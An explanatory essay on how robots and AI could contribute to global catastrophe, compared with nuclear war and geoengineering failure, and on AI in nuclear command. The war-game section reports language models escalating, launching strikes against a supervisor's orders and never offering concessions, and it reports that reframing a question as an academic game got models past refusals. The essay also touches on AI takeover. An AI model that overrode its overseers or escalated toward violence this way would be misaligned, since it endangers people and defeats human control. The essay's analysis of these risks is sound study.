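# Robots as contributors to global catastrophe, compared with nuclear war and geoengineering failure

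## What counts as a robot, a global catastrophe and a contribution to one

Researchers study robots, and the AI systems that direct some of them, as possible contributors to a global catastrophe, an event that severely harms humanity worldwide. A robot might kill people as a weapon, set off a nuclear war, fail at a job on which the world's climate depends, or carry out physical tasks for an AI system that has seized control. Research on such catastrophes began with nuclear weapons and later expanded to include robots, partly through work on military AI and partly through work on law. In *Liability Law for Present and Future Robotics Technology*, White and Baum (2017) pointed out that no court would remain to assign blame after a global catastrophe.

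Some of the disagreement about robots and catastrophe is about what the words mean. If every computer program is a robot, robots are already involved in nearly everything that could go wrong, but if only walking, human-shaped machines count, they are involved in almost nothing. "Catastrophe" can likewise mean anything from a million deaths to the death of everyone.

### Robots, software and simple automation

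A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings, selects an action by computation and acts physically. This is close to engineers' sense-think-act definition. *Robotics and the Lessons of Cyberlaw* (Calo, 2015) shows why the definition needs all three parts. A laptop with a camera senses and processes but does not act physically, while a remote-control car with a camera senses and moves but has a person doing the thinking. These abilities come in degrees, so some machines are borderline cases.

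An AI system, by contrast, is software that performs tasks associated with intelligence, whether or not it controls a robot. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence and Robotics* classes some systems as only AI, some as only robots, and some as both. Typical factory robots still follow a fixed script with very little sensing and no learning. The roboticist Brooks, in *The word “robot” has been hijacked. Twice*, recalls that the first ones, which General Motors installed in 1961, had no computers and could not detect whether the metal they worked on was there. Strictly, those machines were simple automation, performing a fixed sequence of motions, but everyone called them robots and still does. Brooks objects that since about 1994 people have also used "robot" and "bot" for web crawlers and chat programs, which have no bodies.

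Four cases test the definition.

Whether a thermostat is a robot is the classic puzzle. Matarić, in *The Robotics Primer*, puts the question to students and leaves it open, while Jenkins, in *Robotics Introduction and Philosophy*, a lecture at Brown University, calls it a simple robot. The old kind, in which a metal strip bends as the room warms and opens a switch, does not qualify because it does no computation. A digital one technically qualifies, as does a modern washing machine, which moves, senses and computes, though the University of Illinois' *What is Robotics?* observes that few people would call a washing machine a robot. It seems best to class the digital thermostat and the washing machine as simple automation, since they run through a narrow routine with hardly any choice of action. How we classify thermostats matters little, but simple automation can still be dangerous. A crude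 switch wired to a weapon could do great harm without being a robot in any interesting sense.

A guided missile that homes on heat or sound is a robot, because it repeatedly detects its target, calculates a correction and moves its fins until it hits. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) traces such "fire and forget" weapons back to the sound-tracking torpedoes of the Second World War. A bullet is not a robot, because nothing in it computes. A homing missile is not necessarily an autonomous weapon, which is a weapon that selects and attacks targets without a human decision on each attack. If an officer picks the target ship and launches the missile, the missile only steers. The automatic guns that dozens of navies carry as a last defence against incoming missiles come much closer to being autonomous weapons,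 because they can operate without an officer making those decisions.

Authorities disagree about whether armed drones are robots. Matarić holds that a machine under remote human control is not a true robot. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) is nearly as strict. Its *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2021) requires a robot to have "a degree of autonomy" and classes a remotely operated manipulator arm as a "robotic device". A draft revision, *Robotics — Vocabulary* (2025), keeps both points. The University of Illinois text, by contrast, reports that most people would call a remote-controlled drone a robot. Calo observes that a human pilot largely controls a Predator drone, but that some military drones can fly to a point the pilot clicks on a map, hold a pattern or land by themselves. This mostly resolves the disagreement, because such a drone flies as a robot even when a person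 decides on every shot. So it makes sense to count drones as robots and to ask separately whether a person or the machine controls firing.

The hardest case is a chatbot with a bank account that writes to strangers and pays them to carry parcels or mix chemicals. Calo's criterion is that a system acts to the extent that it directly changes its environment, and that merely providing information is not acting. By that standard, the chatbot only provides information to the people who act. But Calo also imagines a similar system, a room with a projected figure, sensors, speakers and a line of credit that can order takeout food, and thinks it would take "a somewhat arbitrary purism" to deny that this system acts upon the world.

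A chatbot that acts through hired helpers is an AI system, not a robot, however much it gets done. This fairly strict definition is useful for questions of catastrophe because the chatbot depends on people who can refuse, get suspicious, call the police or die, and a robot removes that dependence.

### Global catastrophe and extinction

There is no agreed threshold for a global catastrophe. Tang and Kemp (2024), in *A Fate Worse Than Warming?*, a study of the dangers of artificially cooling the planet, require the loss of 10 to 25 percent of the world's population and the disruption of at least one critical global system. Maas and colleagues use a much lower threshold of one million deaths within minutes to several years, across at least several regions of the world. They chose it because weapons can produce borderline cases, with hundreds of thousands or a few million dead, that hardly arise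 with asteroids. In an influential early definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković count either 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss as a global catastrophe.

Extinction is the death of every human being, far more deaths than any of these. The United Nations projected a world population of 8.30 billion for July 1, 2026, according to Statistics Times' *World population* (2026).

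| Threshold | Deaths | Share of population | Survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maas and colleagues | 1 million | 0.012% | 8.299 billion |
| Bostrom and Ćirković | 10 million | 0.12% | 8.29 billion |
| Tang and Kemp, lower end | 830 million | 10% | 7.47 billion |
| Tang and Kemp, upper end | about 2.1 billion | 25% | about 6.2 billion |
| Extinction | 8.3 billion | 100% | none |

The highest threshold for a global catastrophe is about 2,000 times the lowest. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives a July population of 8.2 billion, which differs from another respectable estimate by roughly 100 million. That difference is ten times the death toll that Bostrom and Ćirković require for a global catastrophe.

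The influenza pandemic of 1918 killed an estimated 3 to 6 percent of the people then alive, which meets the two lower thresholds for a global catastrophe but not the 10 percent one. The Black Death may have reached 10 percent. With a threshold of one million deaths, a big conventional war can qualify, and any robot that took part would count as a contributor, however minor its role. The 10 percent threshold is therefore more useful for comparison with nuclear war.

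The gap between a global catastrophe and extinction matters more. A disaster that killed 99 percent of humanity would leave 83 million people, about the population of Germany. One that killed 99.99 percent would leave 830,000. Anyone who argues that robots could cause extinction has to explain what happens to those survivors, and showing that robots could kill a quarter of the population doesn't explain that.

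A definition based only on deaths could also miss an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain control over humanity's future and people cannot take it back, because a takeover might in principle kill few people. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) uses a definition that would include one, since it covers either several million deaths or severe disruption of the global social and political order. Chin distinguishes this from existential risk, which threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential. Extinction would destroy that potential, and so might a takeover that left everyone alive.

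### Five ways to contribute

A robot can contribute to a global catastrophe in at least five ways. The examples are invented.

1. It does the killing. An army releases an enormous fleet of armed drones, which hunt people down in city after city.
2. It triggers another hazard. In a standoff between two nuclear powers, an uncrewed boat misreads a manoeuvre and sinks a patrol ship. Retaliation climbs until one side launches nuclear weapons, and smoke from the burning cities brings on nuclear winter, a global cooling that ruins harvests.
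3. It is a safeguard that fails. Automated aircraft keep the Earth cool by spreading reflective particles in the upper atmosphere, a technique called stratospheric geoengineering. A software fault grounds the fleet, nobody gets it flying again, and the planet warms rapidly, which is termination shock.
4. It makes an existing hazard worse. Farms and grain ports have replaced their workers with machines that need satellite navigation and imported parts. A war cuts off both in a year of failed harvests, and the food that does exist never reaches the people who need it.
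5. It gives an AI system physical reach. An AI system that has taken over a country's computers still needs someone to repair the power lines. With enough robots it does not need people for that.

Tang and Kemp apply a more general scheme to geoengineering but mean it for any complex risk. It covers direct harm, interaction with other hazards, systemic risk (small failures that spread through connected systems) and latent risk, which lies dormant until conditions change. The grain ports are a latent risk because they work well, perhaps better than the old ones, until the war. Physical reach for an AI system doesn't clearly fit any of these categories, which is one reason to list it separately.

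The five can overlap in a single event, but they call for different remedies. Chin distinguishes systems that succeed at something people do not want from systems that fail at something people do want. Better engineering would help with the grounded aircraft, which do not work as their makers intended, but it would make the hunting drones deadlier, because they already do what they were built to do.

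### Contributor and sole cause

The drone fleet is the only one of the five examples in which the robot comes near to causing the catastrophe by itself. The uncrewed boat sinks one ship, and the aircraft stay on the ground. If the test is whether a robot could cause a catastrophe with nothing else going wrong, the boat and the aircraft would wrongly be classed as safe.

A contributor is something that makes a catastrophe more likely or more severe without having to be its only cause. A little arithmetic makes this precise. Let *p* be the yearly probability of some catastrophe without the machine, and *d* the number of people it would kill. Let *p′* and *d′* be the same quantities with the machine in place. The machine's contribution, in expected deaths per year, is

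*p′d′ − pd*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 1 percent and *d* is 830 million, so the expected toll is 8.3 million deaths a year. A robot that raises the probability to 1.1 percent adds 830,000 expected deaths a year, even if it never hurts anyone directly. A robot that leaves the probability unchanged but makes the disaster 10 percent deadlier adds the same number. Triggers and failed safeguards mainly affect *p*, while the grain ports affect *d*.

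Contributions in this sense are not shares of a fixed total, because a catastrophe can have more than one necessary cause. If the war in the second example needed both a tense standoff and a misreading by the boat, removing either would have prevented it. The boat's firing first and the human leaders' launch order both contributed to the war, and neither excuses the other.

Two research findings suggest that a technology can be more dangerous as a contributor to a global catastrophe than as its sole cause. Maas and colleagues judge that autonomous weapons are unlikely to be a global catastrophic risk in their own right in the near term, given their cost and how many anyone could build, but they see significantly higher potential for catastrophe where military AI interacts with nuclear weapons. Tang and Kemp found no direct ecological effect of geoengineering that seems remotely capable of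 causing a global catastrophe, though they do not rule out an unforeseen tipping point. They are more worried that a sudden end to geoengineering could greatly increase the deaths from some other disaster.

It is also easy to define contribution too broadly. Steel, radios and roads contribute to every war, and a definition that includes everything is useless. The formula guards against this to some extent, because it compares the machine with whatever would have been used instead. A human crew might also have misread the manoeuvre and opened fire, so the robot's contribution is only the difference between its record and theirs. That difference can be negative, as when a sensor makes war less likely by filtering out false alarms better than a tired officer does. Estimating *p* with and without the machine is hard, and for events that have never happened it is mostly guesswork. Tang and Kemp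 do not base their analysis on probabilities and ask only which pathways are plausible. This approach is a reasonable start, but it cannot rank one contributor above another.

Baum (2014) grouped stratospheric geoengineering with artificial general intelligence (AI with abilities roughly as broad as a person's) as technologies that promise large benefits but risk catastrophic failure, and cited the first nuclear weapon test as a precedent. Nuclear war is a useful comparison for robots because the arsenals already exist, so a decision or a mistake would be enough to cause a catastrophe. Geoengineering is useful because it would need constant upkeep, probably by aircraft flying for decades, and harm could result if the machines stopped.

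## How nuclear war could become a global catastrophe

Nine countries together have roughly 12,000 nuclear weapons (Robock, Xia and Mian, 2026, *Willful ignorance of the global impact of nuclear war*). About 9,615 warheads were deployable in June 2025 (Xu, Xia and colleagues, 2026, *Impacts of Nuclear War on Human Health from Changed Surface Ultraviolet Radiation*). Most of the others are retired and waiting to be dismantled. New START, the last treaty capping the largest arsenals, expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it.

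In the largest war that climate scientists commonly model, 4,400 warheads hit cities in the United States, Russia, China, Japan and western Europe, and about 360 million people die directly. That is around 5 percent of the world population the modellers used, half the 10 percent minimum that Tang and Kemp set for a global catastrophe. To reach that minimum, a nuclear war would probably have to kill people in countries where no bomb falls, and famine is the main way it could do so.

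### From burning cities to famine

The flash from a nuclear explosion over a city ignites material kilometres away. The blast wave can blow flames out, but it also wrecks buildings and starts more fires in the rubble. These fires affect the climate more than the explosion itself does, because they can release many times more material than the mushroom cloud contains.

Much then depends on whether the fires merge. In an ordinary large fire, the wind pushes a front along. In a firestorm, many fires join under a single column of rising hot air, which sucks in wind from all sides, and generally everything flammable inside burns. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025), a review that Congress requested, compares wartime cases. Incendiary bombs caused a firestorm in Hamburg in July 1943 that sent smoke 9 to 12 kilometres up. The atomic bomb also caused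 a firestorm in Hiroshima, but the fire in Nagasaki covered only about a quarter as much area as Hiroshima's, perhaps because there was less to burn and because hills shielded parts of the city from the flash.

Smoke lasts longer if it rises higher. In the troposphere, the lowest layer of the atmosphere, rain removes most smoke within a week or so. The stratosphere above it has almost no rain, so particles can stay there for years. Smoke can get there gradually, because soot absorbs sunlight, warms the air around it and rises further. Satellites tracked smoke from the Australian wildfires as it climbed from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020.

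Winds would spread the soot around the northern hemisphere within months and fairly evenly over both hemispheres after two or three years. For smaller amounts, the National Academies estimate that each million tonnes of soot in the stratosphere blocks about 2.7 watts of sunlight per square metre of the Earth's surface. The effect levels off once the soot is very thick, since soot can't block light that other soot has already blocked.

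Land would start to cool within one to three months. The upper ocean responds over about a decade, so some of the cold would outlast the smoke. The cooling would also reinforce itself, because snow and sea ice would spread and reflect more sunlight, and colder air would hold less water vapour, a greenhouse gas.

After a nuclear war, less light and weaker monsoon rains would make crops ripen late or not at all. Russia and the United States, which export a lot of grain, are at latitudes where losses would be worst, and governments that are short of food tend to stop exports. Countries in Africa and the Middle East that depend on imports could go hungry even if their own harvests fell much less. Food stocks would cover most of the shortage in the first year, so the famine would come mainly in the second.

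### How many people might die

The best-known estimates come from a 2022 study by Xia, Robock and colleagues. They ran a climate model for six amounts of soot and put the results into models of crops and fisheries. Four of the six cases show the pattern. Shares are given as a fraction of the 6.7 billion people in the countries they covered.

| Soot in the stratosphere | War | Warheads on cities | Killed directly | Without food by the end of year 2 | Share without food |
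|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million | 4% |
| 16 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million | 14% |
| 47 million tonnes | India and Pakistan | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion | 37% |
| 150 million tonnes | United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion | 80% |

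The average temperature over the world's farmland falls by as much as 1.5°C in the smallest case and 14.8°C in the largest. During the last ice age, the world as a whole was about 5°C colder than now. Production of the main crops drops by 7 percent over the first five years in the smallest case, by up to half with 47 million tonnes of soot, and by around 90 percent in the third and fourth years with 150 million tonnes. Even a 7 percent drop would be the largest since records began in 1961. Robock and colleagues note that Jägermeyr and colleagues used several crop models for the smallest case and found a loss of about 12 percent in the first year.

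The usually cited India-Pakistan war, with 100 small warheads, would easily pass the lower thresholds but would not reach the 10 percent threshold. A war between the two countries with more warheads could reach it.

Xia's team assumed that all international food trade stops, that people eat half of the grain now fed to animals, and that each country gives a bare survival ration to as many people as it can and nothing to the others. The 5.3 billion in the famine column is the number of people for whom no food would be left under those assumptions. Robock and colleagues now put the figure at about 6 billion for the largest case, on broadly similar assumptions.

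With 47 million tonnes of soot, there would still be enough food for everyone if people ate all the animal feed, wasted nothing and shared food equally across the world. Nobody expects that to happen during a famine, but it means that the 2.5 billion deaths in that case depend on politics as well as harvests. Sharing could not save everyone in the 150 million tonne case, because the remaining food would be less than half of what people need to survive.

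The newest modelling deals with ultraviolet light. Soot heats the stratosphere, which speeds up reactions that destroy ozone. Earlier simulations of the smallest war gave a global ozone loss of about 25 percent. A 2025 simulation that included chlorine and bromine from burning cities gave about 40 percent. Xu and colleagues estimated that this would cause up to 75,000 extra skin cancer deaths over the following century. For the largest war, they estimated about 17,000 fewer skin cancer deaths than without it, because the smoke would block so much ultraviolet light. These numbers are tiny compared with the number of deaths from famine, and the calculation leaves out deaths from war and hunger. Damage to crops from ultraviolet light could matter more, but researchers have not yet quantified it.

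### What scientists disagree about

*How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as divided. Most of the dispute is about how much soot would reach the stratosphere. They disagree less about how the climate would respond to a given amount. When different groups put 5 million tonnes of soot into their full climate models, they get a maximum global cooling of about 1.4°C, give or take 0.2°C.

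How much a nuclear war would cool the world depends above all on how much material there is to burn in the cities hit. In 2018, Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, simulated a war between India and Pakistan with 100 warheads. They assumed about 1 gram of burnable material per square centimetre of city, because they considered the cities largely concrete, and only about 0.8 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. That would cool the world by roughly 0.2°C, using the National Academies' rule of thumb for small wars of 0.27°C per million tonnes. Wagman and colleagues tested the fuel assumption in 2020 with a different model. They got global cooling with 16 grams per square centimetre but essentially none with 1 gram, because the smoke stayed low and rain removed it.

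Critics reply that the Los Alamos fire simulation ended too early, since smoke can take days to rise into the stratosphere. This objection seems fair, but it doesn't establish how much fuel there is in Karachi or Delhi. The National Academies found that researchers know less about the fuel in cities than in forests.

Researchers also disagree about the colour of the smoke. Some simulations treat it as pure black carbon, which absorbs the most sunlight and so rises highest. The Australian wildfire smoke was only about 2.5 percent black carbon, and most of it stayed below 22 kilometres. Burning cities might produce blacker smoke than burning forests, so the wildfires may be a poor guide. Paler smoke could still do harm. When Pausata and colleagues added 15 million tonnes of organic particles to 5 million tonnes of soot, the loss of sunlight in the first year grew by about a fifth, and Wagman's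 team found an increase of about three quarters for a similar mixture. Models also differ on how long soot stays up, from two or three years to about eight.

The National Academies estimated from the Australian fires that 28 percent of smoke reaches the stratosphere, with an uncertainty of 27 percentage points.

The National Academies committee did not settle the argument. It did no modelling of its own, left out radioactive fallout as outside its assignment, and did not connect any particular war to a particular outcome. It proposed four scenarios for future modelling, with 2,000 warheads, 400, 150 and one. The largest is less than half the size of the 4,400-warhead scenario behind the most alarming famine figures. The committee assumed that countries would fire about half of their stockpiles and asked for a realistic mix of urban and non-urban targets, since a warhead that hits a missile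 silo in open country burns far less than one that hits a city.

The committee judged that scientists understand the climate's response fairly well, and that the fires and the human reaction are among the biggest uncertainties. Because each step depends on the one before, the uncertainty grows at each step. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, the committee advised studying the range of possible outcomes more and the extreme cases less. A United Nations panel is due to report on the same questions in 2027.

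The fuel dispute matters less for the largest war than for a regional one. If the fires in a US-Russian war produced only a fifth of the soot that Xia's team assumed, that would still be 30 million tonnes, slightly more than in one of the team's middle cases, in which 1.4 billion people run out of food. A regional war leaves much less margin for error, and on the Los Alamos assumptions it would hardly affect harvests. If American and Russian cities also had as little to burn as Reisner's team assumed for South Asia, the famine from the largest war might shrink drastically too, but that is a large assumption to rely on.

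Human adaptation is even harder to model. Xia's team did not include a switch to hardier crops, greenhouses, or foods that need little sunlight, such as mushrooms and protein grown from bacteria. These could save many lives if people got them working within a year or so. The team also left out shortages of fuel, fertiliser and seeds, as well as fallout, all of which would make the famine worse. Robock and colleagues think the models probably understate the harm. They may be right, but some omissions make the estimated famine too severe and others make it too mild, and nobody has shown which effect is larger.

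### The probability of a nuclear war

Analysts often estimate the probability of nuclear war at 0.1 to 1 percent per year. No one can calculate this probability from past frequency, because two sides have never used nuclear weapons against each other in a war.

The absence of nuclear war in the roughly 77 years since the Soviet Union became the second nuclear power in 1949 gives some evidence about the annual probability of one. At a constant 1 percent a year, the chance of avoiding nuclear war for that long would have been 46 percent. At 0.1 percent, it would have been 93 percent. The record therefore favours the lower figure by only about two to one, which is weak evidence. It does count against much higher figures, since at 3 percent a year the chance would have been under 10 percent.

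A second method starts from near misses. Martin Hellman, in *Risk Analysis of Nuclear Deterrence* (2008), counted the Cuban Missile Crisis as the one crisis of its kind in about 50 years, a rate of 2 percent per year. Hellman relied on judgement for the next two numbers, giving such a crisis a 10 to 50 percent chance of leading to the use of a nuclear weapon, and that first use a 10 to 50 percent chance of growing into full-scale war. Multiplying the three numbers gives a 0.02 to 0.5 percent chance per year of full-scale war by this one route.

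Analysts can also use a fault tree, a method engineers developed for complicated systems such as missiles and nuclear reactors. They put the disaster at the top and work down through the events that could produce it. They multiply the probabilities of events that must all happen, and roughly add the probabilities of events that would each be enough alone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a serious false alarm reaches a head of state once in ten years, that one in ten such alarms comes during a crisis, and that the leader believes one in ten of those and launches. The probability of a launch by this route is then 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1 percent per year. Other branches would cover deliberate attacks, accidents and faults in automated early warning.

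Multiplying the probabilities gives the right answer only if each one takes account of the events before it. A crisis may make false alarms both more frequent and more believable, in which case using peacetime averages will give an answer that is too low. In 2013, Barrett, Baum and Hostetler built a detailed tree of this kind for an accidental US-Russian war, and their range of plausible answers spanned more than a factor of a hundred. The 0.1 to 1 percent range is therefore only a rough guide, and the true figure could lie outside it.

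Small yearly probabilities add up. If the probability of war in any one year is *p*, the chance of getting through that year is 1 − *p*, and the chance of getting through *n* years in a row is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The probability of at least one war is whatever remains:

*P* = 1 − (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*

If the chance of nuclear war is 0.1 percent per year, the chance over 100 years is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 10 percent. At 1 percent per year, it is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 percent. Multiplying 1 percent by 100 would wrongly give 100 percent, because it counts centuries with two or more wars more than once.

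The formula assumes that *p* stays the same and that each year's outcome is independent of the others. Neither is quite true, because tensions rise and fall over decades. Someone who thinks that 0.1 and 1 percent are equally likely values of *p* should calculate the probability for the century with each value and then average the two results, which gives about 36 percent. Averaging the yearly probabilities first gives about 42 percent, which is too high.

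These estimates are also for nuclear war of any size, and many nuclear wars would not be global catastrophes. If one in five grew large enough to cause a worldwide famine, a 1 percent yearly probability of war would mean a 0.2 percent yearly probability of catastrophe, or about 18 percent over a century. The one-in-five figure is invented, and no good estimate exists.

### Why most analysts expect survivors

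Even in the worst famine estimate, about a billion people survive. Soot would reach the southern hemisphere, but the oceans would soften the cooling there, and there are fewer likely targets. In the simulations, Australia has enough food even after the largest war, because its main crop is wheat, which the model shows growing well there in cooler weather. New Zealand is also affected relatively little. Both countries would probably receive many refugees, however, and neither result accounts for the loss of imported fuel and machinery. Still, extinction would require every such refuge to fail, including places with fish, stored food and few people to feed. RAND researchers also concluded that a nuclear war would be unlikely to kill everyone.

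Some serious researchers are less confident. Brian Toon and Alan Robock, who have worked on nuclear winter for decades, compare the end of the dinosaurs with a possible human extinction in their book *Earth in Flames* (2025), according to *nuclear winter why study it now* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026). An asteroid impact also darkened the sky, but unlike people, most dinosaurs could not store food or move crops. Robock also co-authored the famine estimates, in which many people survive, so an argument for extinction has to rest on factors the models leave out, such as fallout, epidemics, further wars and the breakdown of industry. Each of these could kill many of the survivors, but it is much harder to see how they would kill all of them.

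## How robots and automation could help start a nuclear war

Most ways a nuclear war could start involve nuclear command and control, which consists of the sensors, communications, people and procedures a state uses to detect attacks and order launches. Machines already do much of this work, and militaries are giving more of it to AI systems. This could raise or lower the yearly probability of nuclear war even if no computer ever gets the authority to launch weapons.

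### Where machines enter nuclear command and control

A warning of attack begins with satellites that detect the heat of rocket engines and radars that track incoming objects. Agahi (2026), in *Before the Warning Becomes a Crisis*, notes that early-warning systems are already semi-automated at this stage. Software then combines the reports of many sensors, a step called data fusion, so that an officer sees one possible missile instead of a dozen separate signals. Staff present the leader with a few options, which software can help them write and rank. If the leader orders a strike, the delivery vehicles largely guide themselves. Russia is developing one that is plainly a robot, an autonomous underwater nuclear drone called Poseidon. A state can also build a machine that helps it retaliate after its leaders are dead.

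Public statements by American commanders place AI mainly in the middle of this chain. In March 2026 the head of US Strategic Command, which runs the country's nuclear forces, described AI and machine learning as "now integral" to its mission because they help interpret vast streams of data. Daryl Kimball quoted the remark in the Arms Control Association's *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (2026).

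Military planners describe a person as "in the loop" if a weapon cannot attack until that person has selected and authorised the target. A person "on the loop" can stop the weapon, but it will attack if nobody intervenes. Neither term covers software that only sorts warnings, so a president who orders a launch because of a faulty computer assessment still counts as in the loop.

### The Soviet Perimeter system

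Late in the Cold War, Soviet leaders feared that American missiles would kill them before they could order retaliation, so they had a system built called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand. It was meant to be switched on only in a crisis. Once on, it used sensors to look for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and checked whether its links to the leadership still worked. If it detected an attack and could not reach the Kremlin, a small crew in a bunker could launch command rockets, which would broadcast the order to fire to the surviving nuclear forces.

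Accounts differ on how much freedom the crew had. Maas and colleagues describe a system that would launch the arsenal semi-automatically, with a few human operators involved. Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, write that it delegated launch authority to a lower-level official, which would mean that a person could have refused to launch.

Either way, people decided when to switch Perimeter on, and the missiles could not be launched without action by at least one person. The machine determined whether the country was under nuclear attack and whether the leadership was out of contact. An officer in a sealed bunker would have had almost no independent way to check either conclusion, so the human safeguard was probably weaker than it looks on a diagram.

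### Six pathways from AI to nuclear war

Maas and colleagues describe six hypothetical scenarios in which AI could make nuclear escalation more likely, but they give no probabilities. Each scenario includes a step that a sceptic could reasonably doubt.

The most direct way is through automated decision-making. A state could let an AI system authorise launches, or let it draw up target lists that nobody checks. A false alarm could then lead to a real attack with no officer there to question it. It is doubtful whether any state would do this, since few have shown serious interest, but Schwartz and Horowitz found a possible motive. They asked more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public to imagine that Russia had invaded Estonia and threatened nuclear attack if NATO intervened. When the threat was automated, the public was 13 percentage points more likely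 to believe it, and the politicians were nine points more willing to back down. Yet the politicians did not find the automated threat more believable on average, so the advantage is modest and somewhat puzzling. A government might also gain this advantage by bluffing about having automated its launches, because outsiders could hardly inspect the software.

A second danger is that AI could speed up a war until leaders have too little time to think. They might also rush merely because they believe the enemy's machines are faster. AI wouldn't necessarily shorten the most important interval, though, because a missile takes about half an hour to fly between Russia and the United States whatever software either side uses. The argument is stronger for the conventional fighting beforehand, in which automated forces could destroy a great deal before a cabinet had met.

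AI could also fail in peripheral systems, such as the electricity grid, the computers that supply intelligence, or the vehicles that carry warheads. A blackout normally makes a launch harder, so it would lead to nuclear war only if leaders mistook it for the start of an attack. That mistake seems unlikely in calm times but much more likely during a crisis.

The fourth pathway is false information. Forged videos or false reports could convince one government that another was about to strike. A third party might do this to make two enemies fight, which Maas and colleagues call catalytic escalation. But a forged speech would not make missiles appear on radar, so it could lead to war only if leaders acted without checking. False data inside the warning system would be harder to catch, though an attacker would first have to get it in. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions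 on Military Use of AI* reports that former military officials are among those who have warned of such "poisoning".

Attackers could use AI to break into nuclear command systems even if those systems contain no AI themselves. Some networks serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so a state might interpret an intrusion aimed at its conventional forces as preparation for a first strike. The risk depends heavily on whether AI will help attackers more than defenders, which nobody knows. It also varies by country. Britain's nuclear command system supports no conventional operations, which removes one source of confusion, while China has dual-use nuclear weapons on land and at sea.

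AI could upset the balance between nuclear powers by helping one side find the forces the other needs to retaliate. A first strike would look more attractive to the side with better sensors, and its rival might fire early for fear of losing its own forces. It is unclear, though, whether any search could find enough of the hidden forces to prevent retaliation. Competition could also push both sides to adopt unsafe systems.

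Only the first pathway requires a government to do something that most nuclear powers have publicly ruled out. The others could arise from ordinary military modernisation, so they deserve more attention than the familiar picture of a computer launching missiles by itself. They all depend on people misjudging a situation, which makes their probability very hard to estimate.

### War games with language models

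Militaries are exploring the use of language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, as advisers, so researchers have tested how the models behave when put in charge of imaginary countries.

In 2024 Rivera and colleagues ran five language models through a simulated 14-day crisis with 27 possible actions, from negotiation to nuclear attack. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that all the models escalated at first and none de-escalated over the course of a game. Nuclear strikes were rare outliers, according to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026). In another 2024 study, Lamparth and colleagues gave models and national security experts a simulated US-China crisis and found the models significantly more aggressive. In 2025 Rongwu Xu and colleagues tested 12 newer models and saw nuclear strikes launched against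 a supervisor's orders, a problem that better reasoning did not solve.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) ran a much more detailed game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash each played six games against each rival and one against a copy of itself, 21 games in all. The models acted as leaders of two fictional nuclear powers. On each turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, and simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and the models saw them only as verbal descriptions.

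Payne also added accidents. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's chosen action with a more aggressive one, and only that model was told. At least one accident occurred in 86 percent of games.

The table gives the share of games in which each model reached each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling | Tactical nuclear use | Threat of strategic strikes | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
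| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, the kind meant for the battlefield, in 95 percent of games. All-out war was much rarer. The last column makes GPT-5.2 look more reckless than it was, because both times it reached all-out war, the accident rule had raised a less extreme choice to that level. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately, and it did so once.

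GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17 percent of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Its win rate rose from zero without a deadline to 75 percent with one. Payne had built the deadlines into particular stories, such as a collapsing regime or fear of a first strike, so the stories may account for some of the change. Even so, a safety test without a deadline would have given a badly misleading picture of this model.

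These percentages are not estimates of how often real leaders would launch, because nobody in the game could die, every game had a winner, and in some scenarios a player was told that its opportunity might not come again. No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. Payne suggests that the models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962. Payne also raises the possibility that human restraint has never faced enough pressure to break, and the games cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

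These results are more informative about the advice that leaders might get. No model ever chose any of the eight available concessions, even when it was losing badly. In the Arms Control Association's *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* (2026), Kimball worries that commanders under pressure will receive machine-written lists of options that leave out creative solutions. A model that never proposes a concession would produce such a list. To find out whether this affects decisions, researchers would have to compare how people decide with and without the model's advice.

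Whether a language model will answer a question about a nuclear strike also depends on the wording. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) describes a game in which two countries compete for a resource and only one has nuclear weapons. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about a nuclear strike, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. A refusal in ordinary conversation is therefore poor evidence of how a model would behave inside military planning software.

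### Drone attacks on bombers and the search for submarines

On June 1, 2025, Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 small drones that its agents had smuggled close to the airfields in trucks. One base was in Siberia, more than 4,000 kilometres from Ukraine. Ukraine said it had hit 41 aircraft, while American officials estimated that it had hit about 20 and destroyed perhaps 10 of them. Some of the bombers were types that can carry nuclear weapons, but Russia had been using them to fire conventional missiles at Ukraine. People steered the drones remotely, reportedly with software to help if the signal failed, so a conventional attack on nuclear forces does not require autonomous weapons.

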